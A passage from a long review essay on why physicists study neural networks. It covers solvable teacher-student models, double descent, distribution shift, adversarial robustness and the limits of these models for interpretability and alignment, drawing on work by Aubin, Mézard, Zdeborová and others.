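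| Ariosto | 2024 | Como, Italy | Understanding how networks generalize and represent data | Yes: accidents, trust and resistance to attacks | Abstract and introduction |
| Huang and Deng | 2026 | Tokyo, Japan; Hefei and Shanghai, China | Success has outpaced understanding | None | Whole text |

Only Ariosto gives a reason that concerns harm to people. Leaving out such reasons is not unusual in machine learning, judging by the famous papers that Birhane and colleagues read, but their sample ended in 2019, and public concern about AI has grown a great deal since then. The two newest texts differ on this point, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than the date. Huang and Deng wrote for specialists in a physics journal, while Ariosto's first chapter explains the subject to readers who may know little about it, and for them a car crash is easier to understand than an energy landscape.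 He also lists the dangers in an introduction, where claims about real-world use usually appear. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only six texts.

### Models too simple to guide practice

In his foreword, Aubin calls for simple models that provide numerical prescriptions for practice. He admits in his first chapter that physicists' models are still far too unrealistic to give direct guidance on a network's size and architecture, the training method or the number of examples, and in his third chapter he calls them unreasonably simple. He mostly considers networks with one or two layers and random inputs. He leaves out most components of modern networks, such as the convolutions that let a network recognize the same shape anywhere in an image.

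Aubin replies that even this setup is hard to understand, and that physicists believe it already contains some of the main difficulties. The theory's assumption that the numbers of examples and weights are of similar size is also fairly realistic. He points out that a two-layer network with 25,450 weights can learn a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, which is about 2.4 examples per weight.

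He and his co-authors used such a model to compare standard ways of training a single-layer classifier on random inputs. The methods all penalize large weights but score mistakes differently. Ridge regression, which scores the squared difference between the output and the label, did poorly. Logistic regression, which treats the output as a probability, came extremely close to the lowest error any method could achieve. This proven result can help in choosing a method, but an engineer building a deep network for photographs can't assume that the ranking will stay the same.

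Three years later, Mézard described limits similar to those Aubin had admitted. He writes that statistical physics works well for networks with several layers only when every unit is linear, so that the whole network can compute only a linear function, or when only one layer learns. He goes further than Aubin by questioning the comparison with spin glasses on which the models rest, since the loss landscapes of deep networks look rather different from those of spin glasses and perceptrons. Stochastic gradient descent easily finds good solutions, often close to where it started, and such solutions are not as rare as physicists would have expected. He concludes that the approach has to take the structure of real data into account to be relevant.

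Ariosto tries to bring the models closer to real networks. Earlier theorists had shown that a network becomes a Gaussian process, a well-understood mathematical object, if its layers grow infinitely wide while the training set keeps its size. He objects that in practice layer width and the number of examples are usually comparable. He therefore lets both grow together and obtains a formula for the error of a network with one hidden layer. For deeper networks he has only an approximate expression for the theory's central quantity, from which such a formula would follow. He tested his bound on modern architectures with real datasets, which goes beyond the setup Aubin described. He claims that average-case analysis is more practical than worst-case analysis, but writes that a suitable theory of how networks learn and generalize is still missing.

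Huang and Deng survey the most recent work, and two of their topics bear directly on Aubin's admission. The first is what happens inside a very wide network during training. If the weights barely move from their starting values *W*₀, the output for an input *x* is nearly linear in the change:

*f*(*x*; *W*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *W*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; *W*₀) · (*W* − *W*₀)

Theorists call this the lazy regime. The products of the gradients for pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much training on one input changes the network's output for another. The kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width, so theorists can calculate the whole course of training. Researchers, including Huang, have used it to predict which networks will train well and to search for good architectures. Aubin said the models could not give this kind of guidance on architecture.

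But a lazy network doesn't learn new features of the data, and learning them is what makes deep networks powerful in practice. If theorists divide the network's output by the number of neurons *N* instead of by its square root, and adjust the learning rate to match, the neurons do move and specialize, but the equations become much harder to solve. According to Huang and Deng, there is still no quantitative theory of the crossover between the two regimes in networks of realistic width.

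Their other topic is the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Because each step uses only a few examples, the weights jitter as if the network were warm, and the effective temperature is roughly

*T* ∝ *η* / *S*

where *η* is the learning rate (the size of each step) and *S* is the batch size (the number of examples per step). A larger learning rate or a smaller batch makes it easier to escape from narrow valleys of the loss. An engineer can set both numbers, so the formula has some practical use. But it ignores a common refinement called momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and it fails for large batches. The comparison with heat is also imperfect. In a physical system with uniform noise, the time needed to escape a valley grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Huang and Deng report a result by Mori and co-workers that the noise of training leads to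 a different law, based on the logarithm of the loss. The formula therefore shows in which direction to change the settings but not which values to choose.

Researchers dispute the reasons for avoiding narrow valleys. Many think that networks in wide, flat valleys generalize better. Huang and Deng credit theoretical work on flatness with a practical training method, sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for places where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. They trace the idea that flatness helps to a 1997 article by the computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, so it did not originate in physics. They also acknowledge the well-known objection that simple measures of flatness can mislead, because in many networks one can make a valley narrower or wider by rescaling the weights without changing any of the network's answers.

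Engineers have learned mostly from experiments how large to make a model and how many examples to train it on. They trained language models of many sizes and found scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the amount of data, the number of weights and the computing power. Engineers already use these laws, and physicists are trying to explain them. Huang and Deng say the mechanism behind the laws is still under investigation. Mézard cites one proposal, a solvable model that ties the laws to the way correlations in the data decay.

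Huang and Deng can name more uses for the theory than Aubin could, but they don't dispute his admission. Their goals for the coming years include a theory that covers the full depth and scale of modern systems, such as transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), and a way to handle structured data, not only random inputs.

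## Essays and talks that ask physicists to join

Huang and Deng wrote for physicists who already study neural networks, while Lenka Zdeborová has written two pieces in *Nature Physics* for those who don't. In *Machine learning: New tool in the box* (2017), she suggested that machine-learning techniques may soon be as common in physics as numerical simulations or calculus, which is a reason for physicists to use neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020), she asked them to explain the networks as well.

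### The 2020 argument

Zdeborová starts from the common complaint that deep networks are black boxes. They are hard to interpret, and nobody has a solid understanding of when their answers are satisfactory. She counts both problems among the reasons to study them. Physicists who use deep networks face practical forms of these problems, such as how to build in known symmetries, how to interpret results scientifically, and how to estimate errors when the training and test data come from different sources, as when a particle physicist trains a network on simulated collisions and then applies it to real ones.

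To show that basic questions remain unanswered, Zdeborová quotes three that Leo Breiman published in 1995, after refereeing papers for the conference now called NeurIPS. He asked why networks with many parameters don't overfit, what their effective number of parameters is (a network with a million weights may behave as if it had far fewer), and why training doesn't get stuck where the loss is low but the error on new data is high. Zdeborová says that all three questions are still open and that most current work in learning theory is about them. They concern generalization, the main reason her comment gives for studying machine learning. Other physicists might choose different questions. The speaker at a University of Stuttgart seminar on the same subject wrote that everyone agrees a theory is missing, but people still debate what the key open questions are.

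She then explains that a theory is hard to build because it has to cover the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data. Architecture matters because experiments overwhelmingly favor networks with many layers. The algorithm matters because good weights are useless if no efficient method can find them. The data matter because training even a simple network can take a prohibitive amount of computing in the worst case, so real data must have some property that makes learning feasible. Engineers also choose an architecture that can represent the data in a form the algorithm can learn, so a theorist can't simply study the three separately.

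Zdeborová compares machine learning today to physics in the early twentieth century, before quantum mechanics, when no theory could explain experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. She blames part of the present difficulty on a division of labor. Learning theorists insist on rigorous proof, while engineers want a lower test error and care less about why they get it. She asks her readers to imagine a physics problem that only mathematical physicists and industrial product developers were working on. The field would lack experimenters who want to understand nature, and theorists who explain the experiments with sound arguments short of full proof.

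Those theorists would work with models. Like Kinzel, Zdeborová gives the example of magnetism, where the simple Ising model explains how a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. She admits that the program's early models are not a theory of deep learning, because they had random inputs and at most two layers, and nobody had solved the equations for gradient-based training. She thinks the same approach can now do better.

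She ends by urging physicists to use machine learning "widely and wisely" and to study it out of the same scientific curiosity they have about the rest of the world. She doesn't mention harm to people, control or alignment. The word "wisely" comes closest, but she doesn't explain what unwise use would be.

Zdeborová also drops the reliability reason partway through. She asks at the start how to estimate errors when training and test data come from different sources. Later, discussing the structure of the data, she says a network learns the right outputs only for inputs of the same type as its training examples. Breiman's three questions are also about such inputs, so a theorist could answer them all without being able to tell the particle physicist how far to trust the network on real collisions.

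### Whether engineering is enough

In *What Has Statistical Physics to Say About Machine Learning?*, a talk in Paris, Zdeborová (2019) raised an objection to trying to explain why neural networks work: "Isn't engineering enough, simply because 'it works'?" On her slide she answers it only with Breiman's questions and the remark "Still not answered!", though she may have said more aloud. That nobody had answered them in 24 years shows that they are hard, but not that the lack of answers did any harm, and deep learning flourished in the meantime. Her 2020 comment even lends the objection support, because she credits most of the progress of the previous two decades to larger datasets and faster computers.

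In *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models*, a talk for a Tokyo institute, Zdeborová (2021) mentions a standard collection of 50,000 training images and asks how many examples a network needs. If engineers use far more than the minimum, she wants to know whether the architecture or the algorithm is the cause. Trial and error can't settle this because it doesn't reveal the minimum.

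In a solvable model, theorists can calculate it. One of her examples is phase retrieval, in which the student is given only the size of the teacher's output and not its sign. About one example per teacher weight is enough to determine the answer, and the best known efficient algorithm needs 1.13. Gradient descent, the basis of the methods engineers use, needs about 7 in simulations, so most of those examples are needed only because the algorithm is weak. If the student has a second layer and many more weights than the teacher, gradient descent needs only about 2. This result also bears on Breiman's first question, since the extra weights make learning easier. But the inputs in this model are random noise, so engineers would have to check whether their own networks need extra examples for the same reason.

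In a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Who Builds Big Pictures From Small Details* (2024), Zdeborová compared machine learning to the steam engine. Steam engines drove the Industrial Revolution decades before anyone understood thermodynamics, which physicists developed because they wanted to understand the engines. She would love to find "the thermodynamics of machine learning", though she says this is probably a completely unreasonable goal. The comparison implies that engineers can build useful machine learning systems without such a theory, but she mentions that a lot of other physics emerged from thermodynamics.

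She could have made a stronger claim, since engineers eventually learned from thermodynamics the highest efficiency any heat engine can reach, and so how much room they had for improvement. In the same interview, she says the sudden changes that physicists find in learning curves are useful in a similar way, because they indicate how hard a learning problem is and whether it makes sense to look for a better algorithm.

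Marc Mézard (2018) addresses the engineer's objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits*, an essay for *Europhysics News*. If a machine works well but nobody understands it, he asks, "who cares?" He replies that without understanding, nobody can guarantee that it will always do its task. Researchers had trained a network to tell pandas from gibbons, then altered a picture of a panda so slightly that no human eye could see the difference. The network classified the result as a gibbon. Mézard points out that such errors become serious when someone fools a machine that is supposed to recognize a STOP sign and brake. He adds that the lack of guarantees could be a legal nightmare.

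Mézard is arguing here from reliability and also, as Ariosto's thesis does, from safety, because he attributes a road danger to the lack of a theory. An engineer would find this argument harder to dismiss than Breiman's questions. But typical-case analysis suits it as badly as it suits Mézard's later argument from reliability, because someone who alters a STOP sign is deliberately looking for the worst case.

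In *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* (2023), Haiping Huang, a physicist at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, calls adversarial examples a significant challenge for practical applications. The most effective defense is to train the network on altered images too, but this makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Huang reports that his group avoided this trade-off by making a network sort its internal representations into clusters, an idea from spin glass theory. If pandas and gibbons form clusters that lie far apart, a tiny change to a picture is unlikely to move it from one to the other. Huang presents this as an early result and expects more.

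Mézard also uses a thought experiment to answer Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, who declared in 2008 that big data had made scientific theories obsolete. He imagines a network trained on many films of falling objects that predicts their paths as well as Newton's equations do. The network could never discover that the same law moves the planets. A physicist can combine Newton's law with the laws of friction, use it on the moon, or find out where it fails and arrive at relativity. Mézard's purpose is different, but by the same reasoning a theory of neural networks would be worth more than a collection of recipes that each work for one kind of network.

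### Why physicists

Even if a theory of machine learning is worth having, computer scientists and statisticians might be the right people to develop it. Zdeborová's answer is that physicists are used to working between proving theorems and building products, with careful experiments and simple models. But machine-learning researchers had already begun to work this way. Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers' experiment with random labels, which she cites in her comment as evidence that classical learning theory fails, gave the kind of unexpected and reproducible result that she considers typical of physics.

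Her argument therefore supports the modest claim in her title, that the job is *also* one for physicists. Her conclusion that understanding deep learning "requires physics methodology" goes further, and even if it is true, people outside physics can learn that methodology. Mézard is more cautious in *The Concrete Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that the problem will need contributions from statistics, information theory, computer science, theoretical physics, probability theory and computational neuroscience, "among others".

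Physicists' experience with glasses has also misled them about neural networks. Glasses have energy landscapes full of traps, so physicists expected training to get stuck. In his 2018 essay, Mézard calls the success of training a mystery despite many theoretical papers, and declines to present the existing conjectures, "including mine". Still, someone who had never studied glasses might not have noticed that this success needed explaining.

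The best evidence for the physicists' method is a case in which they compared a model with real data and then repaired the model. In the 2019 talk, Zdeborová describes work with Sebastian Goldt, Florent Krzakala and Mézard on networks that learn to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained two student networks separately on the same task. The students learned different functions from the real digits, whereas in the traditional teacher-student model they learned the same one. In the model, the error also stayed on a plateau for a while before falling further, but with the digits there was no plateau.

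Goldt and his co-authors then replaced the random inputs with ones from the hidden manifold model. They also made the labels depend only on the few numbers that generate each input, instead of on the whole input as in the traditional teacher. With both changes, the model behaved like the real digits. When the labels still depended on the whole input, the plateau remained. This is a small-scale version of the procedure Zdeborová recommends in the 2020 comment, and the physicists learned from it which features of the data mattered, though it doesn't show that only physicists could have done the work.

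At the end of each stage in her talks, Zdeborová says what the models already cover and what a theory of deep learning still needs. The table compares the early models described in the comment with the position in her 2021 talk.

| Ingredient | Early models | Position in 2021 | Still needed for deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | At most two layers | A few hidden units; also networks with only linear units, and infinitely wide ones | Several wide layers that all learn |
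| Algorithm | No closed-form analysis of gradient-based training | Analysis of gradient descent in some solvable models | The same for realistic networks |
| Data | Random inputs | Hidden manifold model; formulas that match learning curves on some real datasets | Structure as rich as that of images and text |

The largest gap in 2021 was in the architecture. She noted that nobody had even a non-rigorous formula for the lowest possible error when a network with two wide layers, both trained, learns from a teacher network of the same kind.

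### Dangers in Mézard's essays and lectures

Mézard discusses the dangers of AI far more than Zdeborová does in her comment. In the 2018 essay he mentions surveillance in totalitarian regimes and "the terrifying perspective of warrior-robots". He mentions such robots again, along with massive job losses, in the abstract of a public lecture at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara (KITP, 2019), then promises to open the black box so that the audience can understand the limits of deep networks. He mentions these dangers only in passing and doesn't claim that a theory of learning would make warrior robots less likely.

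He went into more detail in a public lecture in Trieste in January 2020. The slides, Mézard (2020), *Artificial Intelligence*, begin with a chapter called "Myths and Reality". It quotes Elon Musk, who calls AI a fundamental existential risk for civilization, and Stephen Hawking, who fears that it may replace humans altogether. It also includes a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, an engineering director at Google, that people will connect their brains to the cloud by the 2030s. Mézard answers at the end of the slides that researchers are extremely far from general artificial intelligence and have made no progress toward it.

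He calls the political use of AI "a major concern for the present" because governments can use it to control populations and others can use it to manipulate information. His examples include face recognition for the Malaysian police and a plan in Singapore to put a camera linked to face recognition on every lamppost. He adds that London's police had announced live face recognition only days before. He concludes that there is an urgent need for control mechanisms and ethical rules.

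This is a call for people to control AI, but Mézard doesn't present it as a reason to do physics. He introduces the two questions closest to his own work, why training succeeds and why networks don't overfit, as a "parenthesis" for the scientists in the audience. He told the ICTP, the institute that hosted the lecture, that his research was then completely focused on learning in deep networks. A better theory of learning might help prevent failures such as misreading a STOP sign, but it is hard to see how it could protect anyone from cameras on lampposts. Mass surveillance is dangerous because the networks work, and a better theory might make it more effective.

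After the release of ChatGPT, Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina, a fellow physicist at Bocconi University, admitted that no one had predicted the recent breakthroughs and that their own predictions were probably wrong too. In *The AI Revolution*, they say they still believe that larger models alone won't close the gap with human intelligence. They call "the understanding and control of machine learning algorithms" crucial and name it as one of two main directions for AI research.

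Of these essays and talks, Mézard and Zecchina's comes closest to giving control as a reason for the research. They go on to explain that nobody can fully account for how the machines perform so well on new tasks, and that people use them as black boxes without guarantees. This reason concerns interpretability and reliability. They discuss misuse, fairness and the power of a few large companies separately, and look to regulation and education for remedies. On a broader reading of "control", theirs could count as a reason from control, but they don't say how physicists would help people to direct or stop an AI system.

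### The brain and recent interviews

Understanding the brain was a main reason in the 1990s, and it appears again in these essays. Mézard and Zecchina expect neuroscience and AI to come together again. Haiping Huang's eight challenges include consciousness and the brain's internal model of the world. He hopes theorists can describe both artificial and biological intelligence with a few physical quantities, and expects their work to make both understandable to people. He also argues that a beautiful mathematical theory is more practical than any current observation, because it allows new predictions.

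Huang writes that a language model can produce perfect sentences that are far from the truth, because it doesn't know what it is generating. This might well harm a user who asks for medical advice, but Huang doesn't mention the user. He wants to uncover the mechanism. He calls the inner workings of these models largely opaque, but presents this as a scientific problem. His essay doesn't discuss AI risk or alignment.

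Zdeborová also discussed language models in the 2024 interview. Her group had analyzed a simplified one and found that with few training examples it relied only on the positions of the words in a sentence, then switched suddenly to relying only on their meanings once the number of examples passed a threshold. She calls this a baby step toward understanding why large models suddenly acquire abilities such as arithmetic. Someone worried about AI risk might want the same explanation, to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Zdeborová doesn't mention danger in the interview, but Quanta condensed it, so she may have said more.

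A year later she and Krzakala joined an international project on the physics of learning, with money from the Simons Foundation in New York. In the announcement, Papageorgiou (2025), *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI*, she says that understanding AI is key to making it more efficient and to discovering the laws behind "the very emergence of intelligence". The first reason is practical and the second is scientific curiosity. One sentence in a grant announcement is weak evidence of what she thinks about the dangers of AI, and the announcement includes no statement from Krzakala.

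## What solvable models show about generalization and reliability

Physicists who call for a theory of learning expect it to explain why networks do well on new data, and some also expect to learn from it when to trust a network's answers. Linear regression is a good model for checking both expectations because theorists can calculate its error exactly and it already shows one of the surprises of deep learning.

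### Regression with a known teacher

An input here is a list of *d* random numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its weight vector has length 1, so its answers also have variance 1. The student receives *n* inputs and the teacher's answers, with random noise of variance 0.1 added to each answer. It chooses the weights that fit these noisy answers with the smallest squared error. If several choices fit equally well, it takes the one with the shortest weight vector, called the minimum-norm fit. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts with all weights at zero.

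Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated how well such a student does on new inputs when *n* and *d* are both very large. Andrea Montanari also wrote a textbook on physics and computation with Mézard, so the work is close to the program. The excess error is the average squared difference between the student's answer and the teacher's. For this teacher and this noise it depends only on the number of examples per weight, *α* = *n*/*d*:

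(1 − *α*) + 0.1 · *α*/(1 − *α*) if *α* is below 1

0.1/(*α* − 1) if *α* is above 1

| *α* | Examples if *d* = 1,000 | Error from the part of the rule not yet learned | Error from label noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 1,100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A student that ignored the data and always answered 0 would have an excess error of 1. The trained student does no better at *α* = 0.9 and *α* = 1.1, and it does worse between those values. At *α* = 1, the formula gives an infinite excess error.

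Below *α* = 1 the student has more weights than examples, so it can fit every label exactly, including the noise. It learns nothing about directions that its examples don't cover. This missing share of the rule, 1 − *α*, shrinks steadily as examples arrive, but the damage from noise grows. Near *α* = 1, only one set of weights fits all the labels, and a thousand random inputs always have some directions in which they hardly vary. Suppose the inputs vary by only 0.01 in one such direction, and noise has shifted the labels there by 0.3. To reproduce the shift, the student needs a weight of 30, although the teacher's whole weight vector has length 1. New inputs vary normally in that direction, so the huge weight makes the student's answers badly wrong.

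The peak disappears when the student has far more weights than examples, because many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly and the student can use one that spreads the noise over many small weights. It also disappears when there are far more examples than weights, because the student can no longer fit the noise and the errors average out.

More data can therefore increase the error, which falls to about 0.53 at *α* = 0.68 and then rises until *α* = 1. A penalty on large weights prevents this. With the best penalty strength, the student's error at *α* = 1 is about 0.27, and Hastie and colleagues find that the tuned penalty gives a lower error than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio.

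Researchers had already seen such a peak in neural networks, where the error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern computer scientists call double descent. Hastie and colleagues credit Spigler and co-workers with finding a closely related effect earlier under the name "jamming transition", a term from the physics of loose grains that lock into a solid. Huang and Deng's dictionary of physical analogies lists the peak as a phase transition point.

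The result answers part of what Breiman asked in 1995 by showing how the error of a model with many spare weights can fall again even though the model fits noise. But in this model the lowest error always occurs with fewer weights than examples, whereas deep networks often keep improving long after their weights outnumber the examples. Hastie and colleagues reproduce this behavior by giving the inputs a hidden structure. Each number in the input is a noisy measurement of a few underlying quantities, so each additional weight adds information about them, and the largest models do best. This supports Mézard's view that a theory of learning has to include the structure of data.

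### Typical inputs and aligned inputs

At *α* = 5 the student looks reliable. With *d* = 1,000, it has seen 5,000 examples, and its average excess error is 0.025.

Subtracting the teacher's weights from the student's gives a vector that describes the student's mistake. The error on an input is the square of the dot product of the input and this vector. The vector's squared length is 0.025. A typical input is nearly perpendicular to it, so the error is also about 0.025. But an input of typical length that points in the same direction as the vector has an error of 0.025 times the input's squared length of 1,000, or 25. The student's answer is then off by 5, although the teacher's answers are usually between −2 and 2.

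Such an input lies about 32 standard deviations from the average in the direction of the mistake. The probability of drawing one by chance is below one in 10²⁰⁰, so no practical test set will contain one. Someone who knows both sets of weights, however, can write one down directly.

In this linear model, a theorist can calculate the worst-case error by multiplying the average error by the number of dimensions. Deep networks have no such rule, so an engineer can't work out the worst-case error from the average alone. Even in the linear model, the guarantee isn't much use, since it allows answers to be off by 5 when the right answer is about 1.

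### When the data change

For the particle physicist in Zdeborová's comment, the problem is that real collisions may differ from the simulated ones, not that someone is trying to fool the network. Theorists can solve this problem too for the linear student.

Suppose the input numbers are independent but vary by different amounts. If *α* is above 1, Hastie and colleagues note, the error doesn't depend on these amounts as long as new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs. If they don't, the same calculation gives an excess error of

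0.1/(*n* − *d*) · ( *v*₁′/*v*₁ + *v*₂′/*v*₂ + … + *v*_d′/*v*_d )

where *v* is the variance of an input number in the training data and *v*′ its variance in the new data. With 5,000 examples and 1,000 weights, each ratio of 1 adds 0.000025, and a thousand of them add up to 0.025.

A hospital might collect records only from patients in their fifties, so that age and the measurements that depend on it hardly vary. If 100 of the 1,000 numbers have only a hundredth of their normal variance, the student's weights for them are very uncertain. That does little harm while the numbers barely change, and the error on further records of this kind is still 0.025. If the hospital then uses the system for patients of all ages, the ratio of variance in use to variance in training rises to 100 for those 100 numbers, and the error rises to about 0.27, eleven times as high. Testing on held-back records wouldn't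 have revealed the problem, because those patients were in their fifties too.

A statistician who doesn't know the teacher can still calculate the expected error for any new input from the training inputs and the noise level. The expected error is high for a patient of 80, which serves as a warning. This is an exact version of Mézard's suggestion that networks should detect inputs unlike their training data and refuse to answer. The warning fails for the input that points along the student's mistake. The error there is 25, but the formula predicts about 0.03 because the input resembles the training data and is dangerous only for this particular student. The warning is also reliable only if the teacher's rule is the same for old and young patients, which a doctor might doubt.

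### Solvable models of attacks

Theorists have also built solvable models of deliberate attacks. These usually assume that the attacker may change an input only slightly.

Random changes of this size do little harm when inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the student's weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The loss of accuracy from requiring the student to withstand all but a fixed fraction of the possible changes vanishes as the dimension grows, but a loss remains if the student has to withstand every change.

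Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use the teacher-student model to separate two kinds of attack. If someone alters a picture of a panda until it really looks like another animal, the classifier should change its answer. An attack is "consistent" if the student's answer changes while the teacher's score stays exactly the same. In a linear model, the attacker must therefore push the input in a direction perpendicular to the teacher's weights. The push can work only because the student's weights have a part that is also perpendicular to the teacher's. An attack of size *ε* exists if

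*ε* · |*w*⊥| ≥ |*w* · *x*|

where *w* is the student's weight vector, *w*⊥ its perpendicular part and *x* the input. The right side measures how far the input is from the boundary between the student's two answers.

Their formula applies to the regression student if the student outputs only whether its answer is positive or negative. At *α* = 5 the student disagrees with the teacher on about 5 percent of typical inputs, whatever the dimension, so an ordinary test would give the same error for a small student and a large one. But an attacker who may change an input by 5 percent of its length can flip the student's answer without affecting the teacher's for about 20 percent of inputs when *d* = 1,000 and about 99 percent when *d* = 100,000. Vilucchio and colleagues show that the probability of a successful attack approaches 1 as the dimension grows unless the student has learned the teacher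 perfectly, though students with few nonzero weights may be less vulnerable.

Training on altered inputs, the defense that Huang discusses, is called adversarial training. In *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) calculates how this training proceeds step by step for a family of models that includes linear regression. The attacker's change can shift a linear student's answer by at most the size of the change times the length of the student's weight vector, so shorter weight vectors are safer. Sabelli finds that when adversarial training for linear regression settles, it reaches the same weights as ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. He also shows that no fixed learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the best weights, whereas one can in ordinary regression without noise. Engineers know from experience that adversarial training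 is sensitive to settings like the learning rate.

Solvable models also reproduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that Huang mentions. In the regression example with noise, suppose an attacker can change an input by a vector of length 0.5, less than 2 percent of the usual input length of 32, without changing the label. Even with unlimited data, the student that does best under attack has a weight vector nearly a fifth shorter than the teacher's, and its excess error on ordinary inputs is about 0.03 instead of zero. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer that learns to classify from examples in its input. Except in one special case, adversarial training against an attack of any size reduces ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data.

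Solvable models of adversarial attacks weaken the objection that typical-case analysis can't deal with worst cases. The data in them are typical, but the attacker chooses the most damaging change allowed, and theorists can still calculate the error exactly. To do so, theorists have to decide in advance which changes to allow. A limit on the overall size of the change, for example, may not describe stickers on a STOP sign well, because they change a few parts of the picture a great deal.

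Vilucchio and colleagues give reliability as the reason for their research. They begin with the vulnerability of machine-learning models and hope to guide system design. In this paper, Zdeborová returns to the concern about reliability that she dropped partway through her 2020 comment.

### From Gaussian inputs to real data

All of these calculations use inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions, unlike real data. The physicists' best reply is universality, which here means that a student's average error stays the same if one replaces the real inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same variances and correlations. Hastie and colleagues prove a case of this for inputs that have passed through a random one-layer network. They don't expect it to hold for all data, but say that researchers have confirmed it in several examples. The match with some real learning curves in Zdeborová's 2021 talk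 also supports universality.

This evidence helps explain generalization more than reliability. A learning curve shows an average error, and two datasets can have the same averages and correlations but very different rare inputs. A formula that predicts a network's accuracy on photographs may therefore be useless for predicting which photographs it will misclassify.

Hastie and colleagues also point out that their linear model describes a neural network only in the lazy regime, and they warn that the results could change significantly if the network learns features.

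Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, take a less exact approach to real networks. They treat a deep network as a black box with two controls, the effective amount of data and an effective temperature. Replacing some labels with random ones reduces the effective amount of data, and stopping training early raises the effective temperature. When either control crosses a critical value, the network can switch abruptly from generalizing well to generalizing badly. This qualitatively explains Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers' findings that networks can fit random labels and that early stopping is the only usual remedy that makes a substantial difference. Martin and Mahoney caution against "extremely broad claims about realistic DNN systems", because real networks have many more controls.

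Later work on statistical physics and random matrices produced a measure that predicts trends in test accuracy across families of large pretrained image classifiers. This is stronger evidence than a match between a formula and artificial data, because other people had built those networks for practical use. An engineer can use such a trend to judge which of two networks is probably better, but not how often the better one will fail. Huang and Deng wrote in 2026 that researchers still don't fully understand where each existing theory is valid.

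### What the overlap leaves out

Mézard wants a theory that lets people explain a network's output. In the solvable models, the main measure of learning is the student's overlap with the teacher. At *α* = 5 the regression student's overlap is about 0.99, which shows that learning has gone well but not what the student has learned.

In the calculation, the error depends on the teacher only through the length of its weight vector, because the inputs have no preferred direction. A bank could train one student on decisions that depend on applicants' income and another on decisions that depend on their postcode. If the two teachers' weight vectors have the same length, the students have the same learning curve and the same overlap with their teachers. These results therefore don't show whether a student's decisions depend on income or postcode, a difference that would matter to a rejected applicant.

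Aubin studies students with two layers, for which theorists need an overlap for each pair of student unit and teacher unit. With few examples, every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. Beyond a critical number of examples, each student unit specializes in the role of one teacher unit. This result comes closer to interpretability, since it shows which part of the student does which job. But theorists can identify the jobs only because they wrote the teacher. In a network trained on mammograms, researchers don't know the units' jobs in advance, and finding them is most of the work of interpreting the network.

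### The teacher is right by construction

The models are similarly limited for studying alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what people intend. In a teacher-student model, the teacher is correct by definition. The labels may contain noise, but it is random and averages out as examples accumulate. People's mistakes are often systematic, so adding examples does not average them out.

Suppose a bank wants its system to follow one rule for granting loans, but the loan officers who label the examples consistently follow another. Let the squared distance between the two rules' weight vectors be 0.2. At *α* = 5 the system's excess error is 0.025 measured against the officers' rule and 0.225 measured against the bank's. More examples can bring the second error down to 0.2 but no further. The bank won't notice this error if it tests the system on cases labeled by the same officers, because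 the system agrees with them closely.

A theorist can add a second teacher to represent what the bank really wants, as this example does, and calculate the consequences of any gap between the two teachers. But the theorist has to choose the size of the gap, because the calculation can't determine whether the training signal expresses what people want. When Vilucchio and colleagues write of "perfect alignment", they mean that the student's weights point in the same direction as the teacher's, which is a good result only if the teacher was worth imitating.

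### Testing or understanding

The physicists' argument from reliability assumes that people need to understand a network before they can trust it. Some philosophers think careful testing is enough. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this view for medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. Suppose a doctor doesn't understand a system that detects skin cancer, so engineers add a second program to explain each diagnosis. The doctor now has to trust that the second program describes the first correctly, and it may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma therefore base trust on evidence from outside the algorithm that its results are reliable, an approach they call computational reliabilism. In *Response to our reviewers*, they report that commentators mainly questioned whether this is a good alternative to transparency and whether reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

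In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Claus Beisbart, a philosopher of science in Bern, asks whether a network that predicts something also helps people understand it. His example is a set of 32 networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, though their makers used hardly any knowledge of meteorology. On his account, scientists understand why a storm occurred only if they have a correct explanation, accept it with good reason and can draw conclusions from it. A network would have to contain such an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether it does. Emily Sullivan is more optimistic, arguing that a network's opacity matters less than how well evidence connects it to the thing it models. Beisbart accepts that networks can help scientists find explanations in other ways, and that people can make reliable predictions with networks they know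 little about.

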